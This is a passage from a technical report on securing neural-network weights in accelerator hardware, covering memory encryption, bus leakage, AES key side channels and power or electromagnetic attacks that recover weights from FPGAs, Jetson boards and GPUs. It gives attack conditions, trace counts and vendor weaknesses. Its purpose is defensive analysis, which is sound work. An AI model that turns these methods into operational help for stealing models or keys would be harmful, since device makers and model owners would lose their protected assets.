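Removing the tree halves the overhead at 64 bytes, and using one code for a whole layer removes most of the rest. These figures aren't comparable with those for Securator, because Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated a different chip and found that an SGX-style scheme had an overhead of 45%. The server chip in the SeDA simulations had only 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which two pipelined engines could handle at 1 GHz. The results therefore show that authentication can add little overhead, but they don't show whether encryption can keep up with a modern server's memory.

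The 2026 design by Xuan and colleagues extends SeDA, mainly in how it chooses block size. If one layer writes tiles six rows high and the next reads tiles four rows high, blocks of two rows, the greatest common divisor, fit evenly into both, so the chip never has to fetch part of a neighbouring tile. Simulated memory traffic rose by 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip, and memory-access energy rose by less than 1.6%. The traffic figures match SeDA's, but much of the team is the same, so this isn't independent confirmation.

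When the chip checks a whole layer at once, it has already computed with the altered weights by the time it detects a mismatch. With one code for the entire model, it detects the mismatch only at the end of the inference. The device should therefore withhold its output until the check has passed.

Both designs also need fewer AES engines. A 64-byte block needs four pieces of keystream, which would normally take four runs of AES. SeDA and its successor run AES once and make the other pieces by XORing the result with the round keys, which are numbers that AES derives from the main key for its internal steps. The pieces all differ, but unlike those in standard counter mode, they aren't independent. The designers argue that this is safe, but a manufacturer should use standard counter mode unless outside cryptographers have examined the shortcut. Standard counter mode would still keep the designs'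 savings on authentication, which don't depend on the shortcut.

### What addresses and timing reveal

Someone watching the bus can work out a network's architecture even when the data is encrypted. According to Che and Wang, Hua, Zhang and Suh showed this for convolutional networks in 2018. Sometimes the traffic is consistent with more than one architecture. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, Che and Wang count 24 structures that would fit what the attacker sees.

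Traffic normally reveals nothing about the values of the weights, but it can when an accelerator saves bandwidth by leaving out zeros, as some do. The amount of traffic then depends on the results of the computation, and Hua and colleagues showed that an attacker who also controls the inputs can use this to recover weights relative to each layer's bias. Writing the zeros too, or padding compressed results to a fixed size, makes the amount of traffic independent of the data but gives up some or all of the bandwidth that compression saves.

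Oblivious RAM hides the addresses completely by continually moving data around and adding dummy accesses, so that the pattern on the bus doesn't depend on what the program is doing. But it uses so much extra time and bandwidth that researchers have looked for lighter defences for accelerators. One of these, DNNCloak, splits each layer into a random number of smaller ones, keeps a random share of the intermediate results on the chip, scrambles addresses, and adds dummy accesses where a layer would otherwise stand out. With an average of 32 pieces per layer, the number of network structures consistent with AlexNet's memory traffic rises from 24 to about 13 trillion.

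In simulations of four networks, these measures increased the time spent on memory access by 26% on average. Che and Wang's main result is that the complete system takes 14% less time than an unprotected network, but that is because it also removes the smallest 40% of the weights. Removing those weights without adding any of the defences would save even more time.

An attacker can also try the popular architectures first, so having thirteen trillion candidates may protect the network less than it appears to. If the architecture is already published, there is little to hide, and the 26% overhead would be better used to protect the weights. A company with an unusual architecture has more reason to accept that overhead. In either case, it is worth keeping intermediate results on the chip when they fit, because this reduces both the leak and the traffic.

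### When equal data gives equal ciphertext

Version numbers take up memory and time, and the makers of server processors have largely stopped using them. Shrivastava and Sarangi write that Intel's earlier SGX, which used counters and a tree, could protect at most 256 MB. The later version for servers protects up to 512 GB but no longer has hardware protection against tampering and replay. It encrypts with AES-XTS, a mode in which the result depends on the key, the address and the data, but not on a version number. Equal data therefore looks different at different addresses but always gives the same ciphertext at the same address.

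This is not much of a loss for weights that never change, because counter mode also gives them the same ciphertext at every read as long as the version number stays the same. The weakness affects data that changes, which in a neural network means the activations, because someone watching the bus can tell when an earlier value has come back. After a weight update, an attacker can also see which blocks of weights have changed.

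Cryptographic keys are a more serious target. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, a study of servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. With physical access to the memory bus, they used repeated ciphertexts to recover secret keys from software running under Intel's and AMD's memory protection. These included attestation keys, which a server uses to prove to a remote customer that it is genuine and has its protections on. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

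A company that runs its model on rented servers may rely on this proof before it sends the weights. An attacker who can forge the proof could trick the company into sending the weights to a machine with no protection, and wouldn't need to break their encryption.

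## Protecting the decryption engine and its key

The on-chip decryption engine's power draw depends on its key, just as the multipliers' power draw depends on the weights. The key is the more valuable target because an attacker who recovers its 16 bytes can read the external memory and decrypt everything stored under that key, exactly and without further measurements. Measuring the multipliers reveals the weights only value by value, and a model may have billions of them.

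Counter mode makes correlation analysis easier in one respect, because the address and version number that enter AES aren't secret. The attacker can therefore know the cipher's inputs without knowing any weights. The analysis also benefits from many runs of AES with the same key and different inputs. Each 16-byte block needs its own run with a new address, so a 10 MB model takes 625,000 runs per inference.

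### The UltraScale+ study

Hettwer, Leger and colleagues (2021), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine*, measured how quickly an attacker can extract the key from one such engine. The Zynq UltraScale+ combines processors with reconfigurable circuits, and its engine uses AES with a 256-bit key to decrypt the chip's configuration data at start-up. The engine doesn't decrypt neural network weights, so the findings apply to weights only by analogy. But the task is similar, since a circuit decrypts a large, valuable file from external memory in a form of counter mode.

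Other researchers had already broken the encryption of several older Xilinx chip families. In the UltraScale+, Xilinx left the AES circuit unprotected but added two measures around it. The chip can check a digital signature before it decrypts anything, which keeps attackers from feeding the engine data of their choice. The developer can also limit how many blocks share a key, which is called key rolling, but Xilinx didn't say which limit was safe.

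Hettwer and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the device, can read the encrypted file and can restart the chip at will. They recorded electromagnetic emissions, averaged 250 recordings of the same data to reduce noise, and trained neural networks to recognise the leakage. With fewer than 50 blocks under one key, they recovered one of the key's 32 bytes. With 190 blocks, they could get information about seven more bytes if the attacker had four files encrypted under the same key. They never recovered the whole key, and they estimated that the next stage would take at least 1,000 blocks, while their method could use at most 256 in a row.

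They recommended changing the key every 20 to 30 blocks, or 320 to 480 bytes. This is roughly half the amount that gave away the first byte, and the margin is there for a reason. A rule of thumb that they cite gives the number of encryptions an attack needs as

$$n \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the measurements and the right guess. They give 0.078 as the correlation for a standard analysis, which corresponds to about 4,600 encryptions. Their neural networks reached 0.165, or about 1,030. Better analysis can therefore make a limit unsafe without any change to the chip, and Hettwer and colleagues expected later work to recover the full key from 256 blocks.

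Their laboratory conditions favoured the attacker. They trained their attack networks on the same chip they attacked, whereas a real attacker would have to train on a different one, and they had a signal that marked when the engine was running. However, an accelerator may decrypt the same weights many times a second, so an attacker could collect recordings for averaging much faster than by restarting a device. Key rolling doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much different data is encrypted under one key, not how many times an attacker can record the same data being decrypted. The figure of 20 to 30 blocks applies to one engine, so other engines need their own measurements.

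### Rolling keys and derived keys

In key rolling, the developer's software splits the file into groups of blocks and encrypts each group with its own key. The chip stores only the first key. Each group contains the next group's key in encrypted form, so the chip recovers the keys one at a time as it decrypts the file.

Small groups are expensive because every group carries extra data. Most of the overheads that Hettwer and colleagues report fit a simple formula, in which four blocks of every group of $n$ are extra:

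$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{4}{n-4}$$

The file grows by about 4% with 100 blocks per key, doubles with eight, and becomes five times as large with five. In the recommended range, the file grows by an estimated 20–30% and start-up time by an estimated 15–25%. The UltraScale+ incurs this overhead once per start, but an accelerator that reads its weights from external memory would incur it at every inference. If memory speed is the bottleneck, 20% more data means each inference takes about 20% longer.

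Chaining the keys also lets anyone who recovers one key decrypt its group, find the next key in it, and continue to the end of the file. The chip has to read the groups in order, which doesn't suit a model that skips some of its weights.

Deriving keys avoids both problems. The STM32N6, the microcontroller whose weight path appears above, does this in the cipher engine for its external memory. The engine computes a separate key for every 32 bytes from a master key and the address, so it can start anywhere in memory and doesn't need to store the derived keys. According to *System security*, breaking one of these keys exposes only 32 bytes. A 10 MB model would have 312,500 such keys.

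The master key is then the main target, because the derivation uses it repeatedly with known addresses. *Memory cipher engine (MCE)*, another chapter of the chip's reference manual, describes two ways to derive keys. The normal mode is "leakage resilient" and protects the master key against side-channel attacks. The fast mode may be vulnerable, so it has its own master key, and leakage from it can't expose the normal mode's key. With 128-bit AES, the normal mode takes 25 clock cycles to deliver 16 bytes and the fast mode takes 14. A third option, a stream mode that uses one key directly, takes 11 cycles and has no side-channel protection.

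Manufacturers can also give every device a different key. STMicroelectronics' *How to use MCE for encryption/decryption on STM32 MCUs* (2024), written for a related chip, recommends this because one leaked key would otherwise compromise all devices. The first start is then slower because each device has to encrypt its own copy. Separate keys help less with weights, since every device holds the same model and one leaked key is enough to expose it. The key that protects updates in transit needs the same care because it can also decrypt the whole model.

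### Hardened AES

A hardened AES engine reduces the leakage itself, often through masking. The STM32N6 has one hardened engine and one fast, unprotected engine. *Secure AES coprocessor (SAES)* gives 480 cycles per block for the hardened engine and 14 for the fast one with a 128-bit key, so the hardened engine takes about 34 times as long. *System security* gives 11 cycles for the fast one. Some of the difference may come from other design choices, such as keeping the circuit small, so the ratio isn't a general measure of how much masking slows AES.

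At 1 GHz, an engine with this speed would decrypt about 33 MB per second. Keeping up with a memory that delivers 100 GB/s would take about 3,000 of them, compared with seven of the unprotected pipelined engines described earlier. STMicroelectronics doesn't publish the area of the hardened engine, but masked circuits are generally larger because they process every random part of each secret, and running many in parallel multiplies that extra area.

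Slow, hardened circuits are therefore better suited to long-lived keys, and faster ones to the bulk of the data. On the STM32N6, the hardened engine can decrypt a stored key and pass it to the fast engine over a private connection that software can't read. The fast engine still leaks information about that key while using it, so the manufacturer should change the key before an attacker can learn much about it.

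### The choice on the STM32N6

| Engine | Speed | What STMicroelectronics states about side channels |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened AES | 480 cycles per 16 bytes | Protected |
| Fast AES | 14 cycles per 16 bytes | Not protected |
| Memory cipher, normal derivation | 25 cycles for 16 bytes | Master key protected |
| Memory cipher, fast derivation | 14 cycles for 16 bytes | May be vulnerable |
| Memory cipher, stream mode | 11 cycles for 16 bytes | Vulnerable |
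| Accelerator's own cipher | Adds 3 or 4 cycles | No statement found in the manual chapters or guides cited here |

The accelerator has its own cipher because the memory cipher engine would slow it down. According to *System security*, the engine's delay of at least 11 cycles and its 16-byte blocks would be a heavy burden on an accelerator with 8-byte bus ports. The accelerator's cipher uses Keccak-p[200], according to *Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)*, which is a smaller version of the function in the SHA-3 hash standard. It repeats its internal steps 9 or 12 times, and STMicroelectronics describes 12 as a compromise between security and latency.

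The hardware holds two 128-bit keys for this cipher, but STMicroelectronics' standard tools use only one of them for the weights, so the whole model is encrypted under a single key.

A manufacturer worried about the key could decrypt the weights with the memory cipher engine in normal mode and accept slower inference. If the model is small, it could instead decrypt the weights once at start-up with the hardened engine and keep them in on-chip memory. The accelerator's four main memory banks hold about 1.8 MB, which would take 55 million cycles to decrypt, or roughly 0.3 seconds at 200 MHz. STMicroelectronics' certification guidance requires developers to reverse each operation and compare the results, as a defence against deliberately induced errors, which would roughly double the time. This approach would use the key only briefly at each start, but the weights would stay unencrypted in on-chip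 memory.

None of this helps if the key is easy to guess. STMicroelectronics' *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (November 2025) disclosed that faulty driver software had made the memory cipher engine encrypt with a key of zero. Anyone with physical access to an affected product might have been able to read its external memory without measuring anything. The sample project for the accelerator's cipher also has a default key that appears in the public documentation. Before shipping a finished product, a manufacturer should try to decrypt its flash with a zero key and with every published example key.

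### What to ask a vendor

- How much data does the engine process under one key? The answer should include the smallest amount that the hardware allows, since a developer may not be able to reach a safe limit. AMD's *DPA Solution Comparison* (2025) covers UltraScale+ FPGAs, relatives of the chip in the study, which AMD now sells. It requires developers to combine key rolling with one of two other protections. With signature checks before decryption, at least 186 blocks share a key, and with the other method, at least four. Defaults also need a second look. AMD's *Rolling Keys* (2024) gives a default of 32 KB per key for the newer Versal chips, or 2,048 AES blocks, and explains that the size was chosen to suit the hashing scheme. Versal's engine may leak less, but a buyer would need measurements to know.

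- Which engine decrypts the weights, and which ones handle the master key and the updates? A chip can have a hardened engine and not use it. On the STM32N6, the manufacturer has to blow a particular fuse to make sure that the hardened engine decrypts the boot image.

- How did the vendor test that engine? A useful answer gives the number of traces, the amount of averaging, whether the testers could choose the inputs and train on an identical chip, and how much of the key they recovered. A certificate is useful if it covers the engine in question and the product uses the certified settings.

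Even if an attacker could learn nothing about the key, the decrypted weights would still be exposed in the chip's buffers and multipliers.

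## What measurements of the chip reveal after decryption

Suppose an accelerator multiplies an input of 5 by a weight of 11. The product is 55, or 110111 in binary, which has five ones. With a weight of 12, the product would be 60, or 111100, which has four. If the register receiving the product started at zero, five bits flip in the first case and four in the second, so the chip draws slightly more current for the weight of 11.

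If the manufacturer encrypts the weight 11 (1011) with the keystream 1100, the external memory stores 7 (0111). Someone who reads the memory learns nothing from that number. But the decryption engine turns it back into 11 before the multiplication, so the product is still 55 and the same five bits flip. A longer key or a perfectly protected decryption engine would make no difference, because the register would still receive 55.

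Memory encryption can affect the measurement only indirectly. The decryption engine also draws current, which adds noise to the measurement. An attacker therefore needs more traces, but the leakage remains.

Researchers sometimes describe an attack as effective against encrypted models when it works without breaking the cipher. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes one such attack on an FPGA accelerator. Encryption stopped the attacker from reading the weights as they travelled from external memory, but the attack still worked because the accelerator processed them unencrypted.

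### Nine weights on a test chip

*Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) makes this point most directly. In its scenario, a manufacturer encrypts a trained network before shipping the device, and the accelerator decrypts it on the chip. An attacker who has the device gains nothing by reading the storage or monitoring the bus, so they measure the chip's power draw. The experiment did not include the encryption, since the circuit that the team tested did the arithmetic but had no decryption engine.

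They gave the attacker three advantages:

- The attacker can feed the accelerator any data, though they don't need to see its output.
- They know the accelerator's design well enough to work out what each register would hold.
- They know everything about the network except the weights under attack, including its biases.

Yoshida and colleagues admit that this favours the attacker, but add that some of it would be true in practice for a device that uses a standard accelerator design or a well-known network.

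The team built two small systolic arrays, which are grids of arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. Both multiplied a 3-by-3 matrix of inputs by a 3-by-3 matrix of weights, all of them 8-bit integers. In the wavefront array, inputs and weights move through the grid while each unit keeps a running total. In the other array, modelled on Google's TPU, the weights stay in place and the totals move. The team recorded 20,000 traces from the wavefront array and 50,000 from the TPU-style array.

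Ordinary correlation analysis gave the right weights in seven of the wavefront array's nine units and in five of nine calculations on the TPU-style array. Most of the wrong answers were about half the true value, such as 11 instead of 22 or 61 instead of 122. Doubling a number in binary only adds a zero at the end, so a measurement that depends on the number of ones can hardly distinguish a weight from its double. With an input of 5, for example, weights of 11 and 22 give products of 55 (110111) and 110 (1101110), which both have five ones.

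This ambiguity mainly affects the first weight in each sum, because the register starts at zero. If the register already holds 1, adding 55 gives 56 and flips four bits, while adding 110 gives 111 and flips five. In the experiment, the correct value for one first weight ranked first after about 200 traces, but other candidates scored almost as high however many traces the team added. For the second weight in that sum, the correct value was clearly ahead after fewer than 100 traces. An error in the first weight also affects the predictions for every later weight, because they depend on the earlier total.

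An extended version of the analysis, which considers several candidates for the first weight, removed most of the errors. It found the correct weights in all nine units of the wavefront array and in seven of the nine calculations on the TPU-style array. Each weight takes part in three calculations, so an attacker would know six of the nine weights on the TPU-style array and have two candidates for each of the other three. The wrong candidates, −23, −5 and −26, were exactly a quarter of the true values, −92, −20 and −104. Two of the three calculations that use these weights gave the wrong values, so choosing the majority result would have given the wrong weights.

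The paper also counts two estimates as successes although they don't match the true weight of −73. They are printed as 73 and −72, which may be typing errors.

A real attacker would not have the true weights to check the estimates against. Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the estimates into a second device and comparing its outputs with the target's, but they knew of no study that had confirmed individual weights this way. They expect the attack to work on larger arrays in principle, although they didn't try one. The experiment is strong evidence that the registers leak the weights, but it is little help in estimating how many traces an attack on a commercial chip would take, because nine arithmetic units produce far less noise than thousands.

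### Microcontrollers

Two years earlier, Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek had recovered weights from microcontrollers by measuring electromagnetic emissions (*CSI–NN*, 2019). According to the comparison by Horváth and colleagues, this attack assumes that the inputs are known but not the architecture, which Batina's team worked out from the measurements. The networks were simple, with each unit taking all the previous layer's outputs.

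According to the comparison, the attack recovered seven bits of each 32-bit floating-point weight. Those bits give only an approximation of the weights, but that can be enough for a functional copy. The comparison doesn't list trace counts.

A microcontroller is also an easy target because it does its multiplications one after another. The study is useful here mainly because the leakage appeared on ordinary processors running ordinary software, rather than on a circuit researchers built for the purpose.

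### The AMD-Xilinx DPU

The DPU is a commercial accelerator that Xilinx, now part of AMD, supplies as a ready-made design. Customers load it into the reconfigurable part of an UltraScale+ chip, according to *Evil from Within* (2023), a study of malicious hardware.

Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, attacked this accelerator through its electromagnetic emissions. "Encrypted" in the title refers to the accelerator's design, which the vendor encrypts so that customers can use the circuit without seeing how it works. The study therefore did not test encrypted weights. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) likewise describes it as an attack on an encrypted accelerator design that revealed how data moves through the accelerator and in what order.

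Keeping an accelerator's design secret may not stop attacks that rely on measuring the chip. Yoshida and colleagues had to assume that the attacker knew the design, but Gongye and colleagues started without that knowledge and obtained it from measurements. Horváth and colleagues report recovering the hardware architecture, the network's layers and 8-bit weights, among other things. *Evil from Within* adds that the encryption standard for such designs has weaknesses, including ways to extract the key, so an attacker may not need measurements to see the circuit.

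The study shows that a commercial accelerator with an undisclosed design, running at full complexity, leaked 8-bit weights, though the attack requires carefully chosen inputs. It is less clear how much of a network the attack recovered. An AI-generated summary of the conference talk describes full recovery of the model's parameters, but it gives neither the size of the network nor the number of traces, which is too little detail to support a claim about all of a deployed model's weights.

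### Nvidia's Jetson boards

GPUs were a harder target because they run hundreds of threads, or streams of instructions, at once, and when a given thread runs can vary from one inference to the next. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had recovered architectures but no weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for products such as robots and cameras.

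The attacker in this study has the device, can open it, and has an identical one to learn from. They know the network's architecture and its inputs. Attacking the 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano also requires choosing the inputs, but known random inputs were enough for the 16-bit weights on the Nano.

The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition architecture with millions of weights, which the team set to random values instead of trained ones. The team also added biases to the first layer, which normally has none, to show that it could recover them.

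| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 (no biases) |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |

On either board this is less than half a percent of the network. The number of traces needed also varied widely between weights. On the Orin Nano the average was about 300,000, a tenth of the maximum. Making the GPU process 16 images at once multiplied the number of threads by 14 but raised the number of traces needed only to about 500,000. The extra threads were mostly queued, so they added running time more than noise. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't rely on larger batches for protection.

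Recording the traces took ten days on the Nano and one on the Orin Nano, and preparing them took another day or two. Each weight then took five or six minutes to compute. At six minutes each, 9,564 weights would take about 40 days on a single machine, but the computation is easy to split across many machines.

The Orin Nano attack stopped at the first layer because one of the GPU's instructions multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the running total. Only this combined result reaches the register that leaks, so in deeper layers an attacker has to guess four weights together, which means $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations instead of 256. In the first layer, the attacker could guess one weight at a time because the input had only one channel, as a greyscale image does. The attack could not recover the biases because they were 32-bit numbers, which also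 have about 4.3 billion possible values.

This instruction works as a partial defence, though Nvidia didn't design it as one. It is weaker against an attacker who controls the inputs. In a separate test on a layer with 784 inputs per unit, the team used chosen inputs to isolate one weight at a time, again with about 300,000 traces on average. They couldn't say whether this would work in deeper layers, where an attacker controls the inputs only through the earlier layers. They think recovering the whole network would take more computing power than they have, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

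Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. This advice is reasonable for a server room but of little help to a company that sells cameras, because its customers have physical access to the hardware.

Horvath and colleagues also compare clock speeds, which show that the attacks had progressed to faster chips. The microcontrollers in the 2019 study ran at 20 and 84 MHz, the FPGA of Yoshida and colleagues at 25 MHz, and the DPU at 320 MHz. The Orin Nano's GPU ran at 625 MHz and the Nano's at 920 MHz.

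### Tensor Cores at close range

The attack on the Jetson boards covered only the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix with one instruction. They do more at once, so the activity of any single thread is harder to pick out. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on the same model of board, the Orin Nano, this time running at 920 MHz.

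The network was small, with two layers of 32 filters each and 8-bit weights. The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. Like the earlier attack on 8-bit weights, this one relied on chosen inputs to isolate one weight at a time. Without chosen inputs, each result would depend on four weights, and the team expects an attacker would need more traces. The team calls the attack a proof of concept.

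The paper doesn't make clear how many traces the new method needed. It gives an average of 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference, and contrasts both with the "millions" it says BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on this board was 300,000. The new method was therefore either about as efficient on average or three times as efficient, depending on which figure is right. Even equal efficiency would be an advance for attackers, because the target was harder and the clock faster.

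Many threads in a GPU multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. Earlier work predicted the current of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* predicts the combined current of a group of threads that share a weight, so part of what used to be noise becomes signal. Adding parallel units therefore doesn't automatically hide the weights better, because the protection depends on whether the units use different weights or the same ones.

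The chip also uses a weight several times during one inference, as a filter moves across an image. When the team combined intermediate values from two or three of these uses, the analysis usually needed fewer traces, and in one example the correct weight ranked first after just over 10,000. They call this a higher-order attack, where the order is the number of intermediate values combined. In cryptography, attackers use this method to defeat masking, but this device had no masking and the team used it only to save traces.

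### One metre away, through glass

A second experiment in *Kraken* had a much weaker result. It targeted an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was 100 cm from the chip, on the other side of a glass panel, and the experiment required no changes to the card.

The team tested one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. They assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each one, and they used the typical range of weights in that layer to limit the possible values to 5,106. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first for one of the three weights, and fifth and twelfth for the other two.

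Random guessing would rank the right value near 2,500th on average, so the measurements clearly contained information about the weights. Recovering the model would be harder, because an attacker wouldn't normally know seven out of every eight weights, and the ranking left two of the three undecided. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical.

Language models pose a further difficulty, even at close range. An attacker can choose the words of a prompt, but the model converts each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers before the arithmetic begins. Because the attacker can't set those numbers freely, the team concludes that the chosen-input method that worked on the small image network won't work on language models. An attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and the exact order in which the cores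 add the results is not public.

Many companies adapt a published language model by training only a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA. The rest of the model is public, so an attacker might need to recover only these additional weights. The attacker would still have to overcome the difficulties above.

The team expects that metal shielding would stop the leakage at a distance without any change to the chip. Shielding would do much less against someone who has the device and can remove the metal.

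### Architecture and inputs

Measurements can reveal a network's architecture as well as its weights. Keysight (2025) describes TPUXtract, an attack by Kurian, Dubey, Yaman and Aysu of North Carolina State University on Google's embedded accelerator, the Edge TPU. Keysight calls this the first successful "model extraction" on that chip, although the attack recovers the network's architecture and none of its weights. Keysight makes measurement equipment, and its tools were used in the work, so its article is also a form of advertising.

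A thief who has only the architecture would still have to train it to get a working model, but nearly all attacks on weights need the architecture first. The DPU also leaks the architecture of the network it runs. *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, a Georgia Tech thesis, presents a separate attack that learns from traces of known networks and then identifies the architecture of an unknown one.

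Encrypting memory traffic doesn't prevent an attacker from inferring a network's structure from the chip's emissions. Padding and dummy accesses disguise that structure on the bus, but they may not disguise it in the emissions, because layers of different types and sizes still take different amounts of time and current to compute.

The inputs also leak, because every product depends on both the input and the weight. Horváth and colleagues ran a network that recognises handwritten digits on a Xilinx board and trained a classifier on the emissions. Without information about the network's weights or architecture, the classifier identified the digit in 88.6% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* reconstructs full-colour images and cites another group that has recovered audio. For a medical device or a home camera,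 leaked inputs may be a more serious problem than the loss of the model.

### How far the evidence reaches

| Study | Target | What the attacker needs | Weights recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | 3-by-3 arrays on an FPGA | Control of inputs; known accelerator design and network | All 9 in one array; 6 of 9 in the other, with two candidates for the rest | 20,000 and 50,000 recorded |
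| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers | Known inputs | Seven bits of each 32-bit weight | Not listed in the comparison |
| Gongye and colleagues | AMD-Xilinx DPU | Chosen inputs | 8-bit weights, share unclear | Not listed in the comparison |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Known inputs and architecture; identical device | 9,564 out of millions | Up to 20 million |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Chosen inputs; known architecture; identical device | 316 out of millions | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
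| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, close range | Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano | Chosen inputs; access to the chip | All 288 in the first of two layers | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, 100 cm | RTX 4090 | Seven neighbouring weights already known | Right value first for one of three weights | 2 million |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Close access to the device | None, architecture only | None for weights |

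The researchers who recovered weights did not report a working decryption engine between the memory and the arithmetic in any of their experiments. The conclusion that memory encryption wouldn't have stopped them rests on the argument from the toy example, that the register receives the same value with or without encryption. This argument is sound for any cipher because decryption restores the original value. The experiments can't show how much noise a busy decryption engine would add, which might be considerable on a server chip with dozens of engines. A manufacturer can find out by running a leakage test on the finished chip with encryption switched on, to check whether traces change when the secret does.

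The trace counts in the table were measured in different ways, so their ratios don't show how much safer GPUs are than FPGAs. Yoshida and colleagues report how many traces they recorded, although a few hundred were enough for some weights. The *BarraCUDA* figures are averages and maximums for individual weights, and the long-distance figure comes from an experiment that didn't determine two of its three weights.

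The studies are also not fully independent. Batina is an author of the microcontroller study, both GPU papers and the survey that compares them, and Horvath is an author of all but the microcontroller study. However, separate groups in Japan and the United States found the same kind of leakage on other hardware, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one laboratory.

Needing a large number of traces is a weak defence when the weights never change. A camera that processes 30 images per second carries out 300,000 inferences in under three hours, and the same weights pass through the same registers every time. A manufacturer can limit how much data the chip processes under each encryption key, but it can't limit the use of weights in the same way because the network needs them for every inference. Sending new weights in an update would help only if they differed substantially from the old ones,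 and as Horváth and colleagues note, the attacker would still have a working older model to train further.

Restricting the inputs is more promising for some products. The attacks on 8-bit weights in the DPU and the Orin Nano all needed chosen inputs, so a device that accepts data only from its own sensor is harder to attack than one with an open interface. But an attacker may be able to replace the sensor, and recovering the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano required only known inputs. Restricting inputs also doesn't reduce the leakage, so an attacker who finds a way to supply or learn the inputs can still exploit it.

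Whether an attacker who recovers the first layer could go on to recover the entire network depends on how errors accumulate and how the work grows with the number of weights. But if customers can open a device, its manufacturer should already assume that some of the weights can be measured, however well the memory is encrypted.

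## Estimating how much of a full model could be recovered

Except on toy networks, published attacks have recovered the weights of at most two layers. A company deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know whether an attacker with enough time could recover the remaining layers. Qaiss and colleagues studied this in November 2026 by simulating the recovery of complete, trained networks.

### A simulation without noise

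The simulation gives the attacker better information than any real measurement could. After every multiply-accumulate, the attacker learns exactly how many bits flipped in the register that holds the running total. They also know the inputs and the architecture, and they don't have to recover the parameters of the normalisation steps between layers. If recovery is still hard, the difficulty comes from the networks rather than the measuring equipment.

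For comparison, the team simulated the same kind of attack on AES and recovered the full key from fewer than ten traces. Their main neural network has eight layers, uses 16-bit floating-point weights, and sorts small colour images into ten classes. They recovered the first layer without errors from relatively few traces, but still had errors in several deeper layers after 150,000.

A functional copy took far less. With 5,000 traces, the recovered network classified images about as accurately as the original, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. The team then tried two larger image-recognition networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18:

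| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Noise-free traces for a functional copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers, but two completed recoveries and one failure are weak evidence for an exponential trend. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 256,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Deeper networks are harder to recover, but this trend isn't a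 sound basis for estimating how many traces a language model with 96 layers would need.

The ResNet-18 attempt used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which the team prices at over $5,000. That is little compared with the value of many commercial models. The attempt reached the second-to-last layer before it failed.

### Why neighbouring weights look alike

The gaps between the numbers that a 16-bit floating-point format can represent grow with the size of the numbers. The gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

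Suppose the running total is 8 and the next input is 1. A weight of 1 brings the total to 9. The next larger weight that the format can store, about 1.001, brings it to 9.001, which the chip rounds to 9. The same bits flip in both cases, so even a perfect measurement can't distinguish the two weights with this input.

Qaiss and colleagues found that two neighbouring weights give the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. At the second weight in a sum, the running totals match for about half the inputs. Late in a long sum, they match almost every time because the total is so much larger than each new product. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have sums with up to 4,608 terms. Extra traces help only if they include one of the rare inputs for which the totals differ.

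AES, by contrast, is designed so that a small change to the key thoroughly changes the result, which soon makes wrong guesses obvious.

### Less varied data and accumulating errors

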